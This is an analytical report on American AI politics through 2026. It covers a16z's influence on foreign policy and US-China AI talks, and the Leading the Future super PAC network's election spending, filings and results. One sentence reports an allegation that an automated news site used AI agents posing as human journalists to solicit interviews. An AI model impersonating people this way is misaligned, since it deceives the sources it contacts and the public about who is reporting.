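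Later statements from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) are mostly about American leadership. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the White House for a "competitiveness agenda" to keep the country ahead in AI. Ben Horowitz went further when he announced the firm's new funds, saying it was "fundamentally important for humanity that America wins", according to Pulse 2.0's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises Over $15 Billion Across New Funds*. By 2026 he was describing a mission to help "America and her allies", and the firm had hired Anne Neuberger, a former National Security Agency and White House official, as head of global affairs. She wrote about working with allies to adopt technology rather than limit it.

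In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z argued that Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open-source AI, and that the values in Chinese weights would shape what devices tell people about Tiananmen Square. An investor who believes this would probably oppose any international agreement that restricted American open weights. That is an inference, however, and such opposition would not amount to a campaign against AI diplomacy.

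### From Paris to New Delhi

Vance set out the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and he said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He wanted American AI to be the world's standard, without excessive regulation or ideological bias, and to benefit workers (Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025). But he added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

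More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain also refused, partly because its government thought the text dealt too weakly with national security. The statement was not binding and contained little about catastrophic risks, so the American refusal mattered mainly as a signal.

Biden's officials had used the AI Safety Institute for diplomacy as well as testing, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. When Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its testing work, and Lutnick told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Its international role was now to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules and help the United States dominate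 technical standards.

CAISI's testing survived fairly well. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But Trump's order that June put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of reviewing new models and left CAISI's parent agency to advise them.

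In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* says no other country objected in this way, and interprets his remarks as scepticism about voluntary compacts as well as centralized control.

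Kratsios was rejecting a power that the UN didn't have, since the discussion forum and scientific panel it was launching couldn't regulate anyone. The panel's chairs later declined even to recommend policies. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could help. The US also sent a White House adviser to the forum's first full session in Geneva in July 2026, where she talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

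Kratsios repeated his position at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered other governments "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant running their own AI on American technology (New India Abroad). A country that did this would control its own rules but depend on American suppliers.

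The administration was willing to sign international agreements about growth and supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, AI and rare minerals under a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories by the following summer, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a separate statement on "AI opportunity", the phrase Vance had used in Paris. China was building a rival group, and in July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

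### Talks with China

Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's administration held no comparable talks in its first year.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart US-China AI talks in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The model "seems to have spooked officials" into the decision, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) gives another reason for the talks, which former officials said would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

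In September the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government kept the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

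After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than Biden's agreement on nuclear weapons, though Bessent gave no details of how either side would check the other's compliance. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad.

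Trump also addressed foreign leaders in Shenzhen that day, but news agencies reported a crucial word differently. He opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), but "any form of globalist regulation", according to AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The first version would rule out strict domestic regulation, while the second would rule out only regulation by international bodies. "Globalist" seems more likely because it fits what Kratsios had been saying for over a year, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also interpreted the remark as being about global rules. In both versions, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful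 management.

### How much of this came from the investors?

Some of the officials' language does resemble the investors'.

| Subject | Investors | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from safety rules | Andreessen (2023): large companies act as "bootleggers" | Vance in Paris: when an incumbent asks for safety rules, ask whom they would benefit |
| Europe | Andreessen and Horowitz (2024): "a regulation-crazed EU" | Vance in Paris: "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry |
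| China | Andreessen (2023): "We win, they lose" | The AI Action Plan (2025), titled *Winning the Race* |
| Worldwide control | Andreessen (2023): stopping AI would take something like a world government | Kratsios (2025): no "centralized control and global governance" |

Only the first row is good evidence of influence. Politicians often complain about excessive regulation and promise to beat China, but few suspect incumbents of using safety rules to keep out competitors. Vance had made that argument at a Senate hearing in July 2024, a few days before Trump chose him as running mate. Andreessen had invested in Vance's venture firm, so Vance may have got the idea from Andreessen's circle. But Vance also criticized Google and admired Lina Khan, and could easily have reached it on his own.

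The officials' careers suggest the same conclusion. Vance and Kratsios, who delivered the best-known rejections, had both worked for Thiel's investment firms, while Bessent, who helped lead the talks with China, came from hedge funds. But three people are too few to show much, and all three were carrying out Trump's policy.

Trump had many other reasons to refuse. On his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit, he ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Republican senators have blocked treaties on the law of the sea and the rights of disabled people, largely because they feared for American sovereignty. This record alone would have been enough to predict Vance's refusal, without any knowledge of a16z.

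Distrust of international bodies is only part of the explanation. In 2019 Trump's first administration endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and in 2020 it joined the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had proposed. Kratsios, then the White House technology chief, supported both. By 2025 the subject had changed from broad principles to the safety of particular models, and many Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship. Andreessen had promoted that association in 2023, and Lutnick repeated it when he renamed the institute. The association is probably the most likely way the investors influenced foreign policy, but nobody has shown that Lutnick got it from them.

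National security specialists had their own objections to treaties. In 2021 a commission appointed mostly by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons because it didn't expect Russia or China to comply. Large technology companies, too, were "clearly overjoyed" at the chance to ask Trump for light regulation, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Bloomberg credits Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, with an "outsized role" in the White House's approach to China and AI.

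The investors probably affected how officials justified American policy more than the policy itself. Trump would very likely have stayed out of the Paris statement even if Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Harris. In *The State of American AI Policy*, even a16z partners Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) named China's rapid progress among the reasons Washington went from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

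### The case against a binding agreement

The main worry is that an agreement would bind the United States but not China. If an American company secretly broke a limit on training, an employee could tell a newspaper and a court could order the company to stop. A Chinese company that broke the limit with its government's help would have much less to fear. This has happened before with a weapons agreement. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then expanded a huge secret programme to make them.

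The argument about incumbents also applies to international bodies, which need expertise and tend to get it from large companies. In 2026 France invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with some start-ups, to lunch with the G7 leaders. A UN agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic. The commission focuses mainly on people without internet access, so it isn't writing rules for its members' benefit. But Andreessen would have good reason to complain if a similar body wrote safety rules.

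A single global authority could also concentrate too much power. To stop anyone on Earth from training a dangerous model, it would have to monitor a large share of the world's computing, and governments that already spy on their citizens would help run it. A country that disliked its decisions would have no other authority to turn to. Some supporters of international rules also oppose a single agency. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that one body couldn't handle such different problems and that the UN should update its existing institutions instead.

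All three objections are strongest against a world regulator and much weaker against an incident hotline or a narrow agreement between two governments that can inspect each other.

### Does a race make limits more valuable?

Supporters of an agreement reply that the race is exactly why one is needed. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Two countries each decide whether to race or to hold back on the most dangerous AI development. Getting ahead is worth 10 points to a country, falling behind costs it 10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. The expected scores, with America's first, are:

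| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | −2, −2 | −16, +4 |
| America races | +4, −16 | −10, −10 |

America scores higher by racing no matter what China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get −10, although both would prefer the −2 they'd get if both held back. A promise alone doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheat who gets away with it scores +4, and one who gets caught scores −10. On average cheating is worth

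4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

Keeping the agreement is worth −2, so cheating is the worse choice once *p*, the chance of getting caught, is above 6/14, or about 43%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, which weakens the claim that China's dishonesty makes any agreement worthless.

But the result depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is zero, as Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster implies, each country scores 0 whether both race or both hold back, so they gain nothing from an agreement. Anyone who expects America to win the race comfortably will also rate racing much higher than −10. The disagreement about treaties is therefore largely the old one about whether AI is dangerous, plus one about whether inspectors could catch a country cheating.

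There is some reason to hope that inspection could work. The largest training runs need as much electricity as a city and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. An agreement between those two countries could cover around 90% of that computing power without a global authority. However, the estimate may omit secret clusters, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets, which is a hard technical problem.

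Before the autumn talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI models and how to slow development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought there would never be a good time for such diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024 (Singer 2026).

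The agreements Trump has reached so far don't limit AI development. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what the software recommended. An official who rejects AI treaties because China might cheat should be at least as suspicious of that promise, which Bessent counted among the trip's main achievements.

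## What is Leading the Future, and did its election spending work?

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs funded almost entirely by Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a federal AI law that would replace stricter state laws, and it supports candidates from both parties who might vote for one. In the 2026 elections it spent $37.6 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a third of that went to two contests. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law, and he lost to a co-sponsor of the same law. It also spent $5.2 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat.

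### How the network is built

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Collin McCune of a16z and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had discussed it beforehand. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Two political consultants run it. Zac Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

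| Part of the network | What it does | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Collects most of the money and passes it on | Almost nothing directly |
| Think Big | Advertises in Democratic contests | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Advertises for Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centres; started advertising in mid-October 2026 | $2.5 million |
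| Build American AI | Nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy | Not disclosed |

The network also works in state politics. In March 2026 it gave $3 million to a Florida committee, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Meta has separate committees.

Build American AI is a nonprofit, so unlike the super PACs, it doesn't have to name its donors. It can run ads about how well a candidate is doing on AI as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", according to NOTUS, a Washington news site.

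The super PACs have to name their donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Ron Conway's SV Angel added $500,000, Joe Lonsdale's company $250,000 and the AI search company Perplexity $100,000. OpenAI itself isn't listed as a donor. Three households provided about 99% of the disclosed money, so the label "the AI industry's super PAC" slightly overstates how widely the industry funded it.

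Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. After the New York primary, Vlasto said the framework should have "strong and smart guardrails".

The launch of Leading the Future annoyed the White House. In October 2025 NBC News quoted a description of the super PAC as a "slap in the face". Trump had given the industry much of what it had asked for, and now a former Schumer aide was going to spend the industry's money partly on electing Democrats. A rival group aligned with the White House, Innovation Council Action, later entered the midterms, according to The Nation (2026). Leading the Future's network still favored Republicans, spending $18.8 million to support them and $10.6 million to support Democrats. All $8.2 million of its attack spending was against one Democrat.

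### How much did it really raise?

In January 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million, and in April it put the total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs reported much less in their filings.

| | Announced | Disclosed by the super PACs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million | About $51 million | About $74 million |
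| End of March 2026 | More than $140 million | About $76 million | At least $64 million |

The nonprofit, Build American AI, must account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Leading the Future said it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, so if it really received $125 million, it had spent $55 million by then. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million, so they had spent only about $1.5 million of their $51 million. Build American AI would have had to spend the rest, more than $50 million, in about four months, which is hard to believe.

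The group more likely counted promises as money raised. It spoke of commitments at its launch, and a16z's second $25 million didn't arrive until February. The announced total then rose by roughly $15 million, less than that one gift, which also suggests that the January figure already included some of it.

White's tracker, by contrast, slightly overstates the total raised. It adds the committees' receipts to get $80.8 million, but Think Big's share includes $5 million that came from Leading the Future. Counting that money only once brings the total from donors to about $75.9 million.

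Leading the Future spent far less than it had planned. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group intended to spend $125 million on the midterms. It spent about 30% of that on races and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, a figure that Stan (2026) cites from Wired in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

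### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that a16z's founders had helped finance. Vlasto had been Fairshake's chief spokesman, and Lehane had helped launch it. The Nation reported that Fairshake's network spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections, a record for a group funded by one industry, and that its ads never mentioned crypto.

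The method has four steps:

1. Raise a huge sum early and announce it, so that politicians hear about it before they take a position.
2. Give modest help to many candidates in both parties who will probably win anyway. They may be grateful, and the committee gets an impressive win rate.
3. Spend millions against a few opponents, so that everyone else notices.
4. Advertise through a separate committee for each party, and talk about whatever its voters care about.

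Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had been sceptical of crypto. When he lost in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The next year Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of crypto token, with votes from many Democrats. Nobody can prove that fear of Fairshake produced those votes, but an AI investor could easily conclude that Fairshake's method worked.

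The two networks also spent in a few of the same races, according to Duong, a researcher at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform.

In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 broadcasting an ad for Chris Gober, former chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, who won the Republican nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that AI committees hide their links to the industry behind bland names, citing Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, which belong to the rival network that supports regulation. Voters would struggle to tell from such names that a committee is connected to AI or where it stands on regulation.

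### Shell companies and a fake critic

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, complained to the FEC that the network's super PACs were hiding whom they paid. Super PACs have to report their payments, but if one pays a new company, which then pays the people who make and broadcast the ads, the public may see only the first payment. American Mission used Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants. More than $30 million went through newly created Delaware companies, according to an investigation by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

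This arrangement would hide the network's suppliers but not its donors, and it may be legal. Campaigns often hire firms that hire other firms. The same organisation made a similar complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign, but the commissioners split evenly and took no action.

Build American AI's behaviour is harder to defend. Wired reported in May that the nonprofit was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, connected it to several fake accounts. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, supposedly belonged to an opponent of AI, and posted pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence to stop the technology. Such an account makes real critics look dangerous, and few readers would suspect that the critics' opponents had created it. Build American AI's reply, that the accounts weren't a "core part" of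 its strategy, did not deny the connection.

In April, the publication Model Republic alleged that the super PAC was linked to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site. The site allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews, and its articles closely matched the network's policy aims.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, used to work for Palantir. He was the main Assembly author of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026).

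The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. It would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the bill before signing it in December, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The signed law resembles SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

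In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary is nearly certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future soon made Bores its first target. At the end of January 2026 it was involved in only one other congressional race, Gober's.

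A rival network, Public First, came to his defence. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded it to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that gets money for its other work can raise election money from other donors.

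| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Final, after the vote on 23 June | $8.2 million | $13–19 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) and the June ones from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Estimates of the final amount spent in Bores's favour differ. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores in total, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan put Public First's share at about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety.

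Some of the attack ads criticised Bores for Palantir's work for the immigration authorities instead of addressing AI regulation, even though one of Palantir's founders had helped fund the network. Bores says he left the company over that work.

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

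Bores may have lost because of the attacks, since the margin was small enough that $8.2 million of ads could have made the difference. But the ads also made him famous and brought in the groups that outspent his attackers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and little-known candidates often start in single digits and then rise. Still, if the network had ignored Bores, he would probably have had much less money and attention, and it isn't clear that he would have done better.

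Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Even if its ads decided the race, it had paid $8.2 million to replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another, though it had also kept out of Congress somebody who knew AI law in unusual detail and would have made it his main subject. Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation.

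Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic hadn't supported state AI laws. That support may partly explain why the group was formed, but a16z was already fighting SB 1047 while Anthropic was still asking for amendments.

### Safe seats and early victories

The network did better in other primaries. In March, three Republicans won nominations for House seats, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, after the network spent at least $500,000 supporting each of them. Axios wrote that this all but guaranteed three new friendly members of Congress, because the seats leaned Republican. The group also claimed victories in Illinois. Moffatt told Fox News that "our recent success across other primaries" had allowed the network to expand.

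The North Carolina winner, Laurie Buckhout, lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against her in that race (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

A win rate says very little unless you know how many of the winners needed help. Suppose a super PAC has no influence whatever. It supports 45 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 5 who each have a 50% chance. On average it can expect

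(45 × 0.98) + (5 × 0.5) = 46.6

winners out of 50, a success rate of 93%. It could have spent the money on lunch and got the same result.

Fairshake's record in 2026 looks a lot like this. It told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the decided races by how competitive they were:

| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
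| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |

Ten wins in 18 races is close to the nine that coin tosses would produce on average, so it is no evidence of influence. It isn't proof of failure either, because the committee may have chosen some difficult races on purpose. But about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported the losing side, including most of the $64 million that crypto groups spent trying unsuccessfully to stop Brown from returning to the Senate.

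Leading the Future followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Apart from the Bores and South Carolina races, it spent about $24 million in 48 contests, an average of $500,000 each. That amount can matter in a primary with few voters and no party labels to guide them, but in a safe seat in November it earns the candidate's goodwill at best.

### November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger about data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan.

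Leading the Future's largest general-election investment was unplanned. American Mission had spent $374,000 supporting Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who died on 11 July. His sister Darline replaced him temporarily, and PBS reported that Trump urged her to run for the seat and endorsed her before she had declared. American Mission had spent about $1.2 million on her by early October. Roughly $4 million more came in the last few weeks, part of it from the new pro-data-centre committee. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

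Estimates of the AI money spent supporting Graham rose from nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote (White) to $4.8 million a day later (Stan) and $5.2 million in early December (White's tracker). Late filings probably explain most of the increase. By any of these estimates, a large share of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election went to supporting Graham, who lost.

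Graham may have been going to lose anyway. South Carolina hadn't elected a Democratic senator since 1998, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas in the same election, so the national mood probably hurt her more than her donors did. Still, the nickname suggests that the donations didn't help. It was strange to launch an openly pro-data-centre committee three weeks before voters rejected data centres almost everywhere.

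The results for AI money as a whole are easy to misread, because the published totals count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $37.6 million | Spending on races by Leading the Future's super PACs |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs together, about $170 million of it crypto's |
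| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides |
| $526.6 million | Contributions from AI and crypto companies and people connected with them |

The last two rows come from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and from White in *Tech Influence Watch*. Adding any of these figures together makes no sense, because the contributions and spending White reports are often the same money at different stages.

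White found that the side supported by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and that those groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers. But $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio. Most of the AI money came from groups other than Leading the Future, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, which spent just over $1 million in Michigan and $810,000 in Maine. Leading the Future's only big loss on her list was in South Carolina.

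Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican in Colorado, who lost. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either camp lost, which again looks more like the result of a bad year for Republicans than of voters' views on AI policy.

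### Why did it hold back?

AI groups mostly avoided the races that would decide who controlled Congress. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two largest networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, though it had reported $34 million in cash.

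Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI. That is probably part of the explanation. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

But holding back also made sense for a network that wants allies in both parties. If it had spent $30 million on close races, it would have been helping one party win Congress, and the other party would have held that against it. Safe incumbents will vote on AI bills whichever party has the majority. The unspent $20 million can also pay for lobbying or the next election.

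### Does it work by fear?

Leading the Future could lose most of its big races and still get what it wants if legislators avoid AI bills for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's signal is that it will target anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry.

Spending by single-issue groups can end a political career. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) describes how pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million to remove Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky. Crypto money helped unseat Al Green, a long-serving Democrat in Texas. Both sums were similar to or smaller than the amount spent against Bores.

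The threat depends on what a legislator expects to happen after she writes a bill. As a made-up example, she might think there is a 20% chance that the network will attack her, and that an attack would lower her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Writing the bill would then lower her chance of winning by 3 points on average. That might be enough to deter her if her voters don't care about AI. If a rival network would spend as much to defend her, the drop could shrink to almost nothing, and she would get free publicity.

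Bores's defenders spent more than his attackers. Fairshake's targets had no such defenders in 2024, because nobody had built a comparable network to campaign for crypto regulation. Other candidates can't count on similar support, because Kovacevich thinks another battle on this scale is unlikely, and a state legislator in an obscure race may get no help.

The threat would be stronger if voters gave AI little weight at the polls. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. If people dislike AI but don't vote on it, a politician risks little by opposing them, but may face millions of dollars in ads about something else for offending a rich donor. The data-centre votes in November suggest that this is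 changing, at least where people might have to live beside a data centre.

Deterrence is hard to measure directly because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to write. The visible cases are mostly evidence against it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched. Hochul signed the RAISE Act when Leading the Future was already campaigning against its author, but she weakened the bill first, as other technology companies had been lobbying her to do.

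The network may have had more success supporting allies than opposing critics. It spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led work on a federal AI law in the House, and about $1 million each on the New York Democrats Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle. Leading the Future helped dozens of members of the new Congress, which may write an AI law. White's point about crypto, that the money was partly a reward for loyalty, applies to them too. Their votes on state AI laws will show what the money bought, but as of early December 2026 they had not yet had to cast any.

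## Do financial stakes explain the investors' position?

By February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz had given $50 million to Leading the Future. Half of that appeared in the filings behind Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Critics tend to see these gifts as a business expense, while the two men present their politics as a defence of start-ups and of America. Their firm stands to lose money from some AI rules, but investors with similar stakes have taken opposite sides, so financial stakes can't fully explain their position.

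### What a16z owns

The fullest account of a16z's holdings is *The Power Brokers*, a long profile McCormick wrote to mark the firm's $15 billion fundraising in January 2026. McCormick, a friend of the firm, discloses that he advised its crypto team for more than two years and that Andreessen has money in McCormick's fund. He puts the firm's assets at over $90 billion and counts it as an investor in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies.

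| Area | Some of the holdings | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Databricks, OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence | Databricks made up 23% of the net value of all a16z's funds |
| Crypto | Coinbase | Coinbase shares had brought the funds' investors $7 billion before fees |
| Defence | Anduril, SpaceX, the drone maker Skydio | A $1.18 billion fund for defence, manufacturing and similar industries |
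| AI hardware | Unconventional AI, Nexthop | A $1.1 billion fund raised in August 2026 |

McCormick also reports that companies a16z has invested in account for 44% of the value of all AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion. That percentage includes each company's full value, though a16z owns only part of each.

a16z raised about $25.5 billion in 28 months. Cooley's *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), an announcement from the firm's lawyers, lists $7.2 billion in April 2024, more than $15 billion in January 2026, $2.2 billion for crypto in May 2026 and the $1.1 billion for AI hardware. According to a16z, it has also enlarged its newest growth fund, which invests in bigger companies, from $6.75 billion to $8.5 billion. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new crypto fund was "100% dedicated" to crypto, while a rival was adding AI to its own.

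A 2% fee on $25.5 billion would bring in about $510 million a year, regardless of AI policy. Fortune had earlier estimated the firm's annual fees at about $500 million, when it had raised some $35 billion in seven years. So the partners would stay very rich under any AI law proposed so far. However, future fees depend on raising new funds, and a reputation for fighting for start-ups in Washington may help the firm do that.

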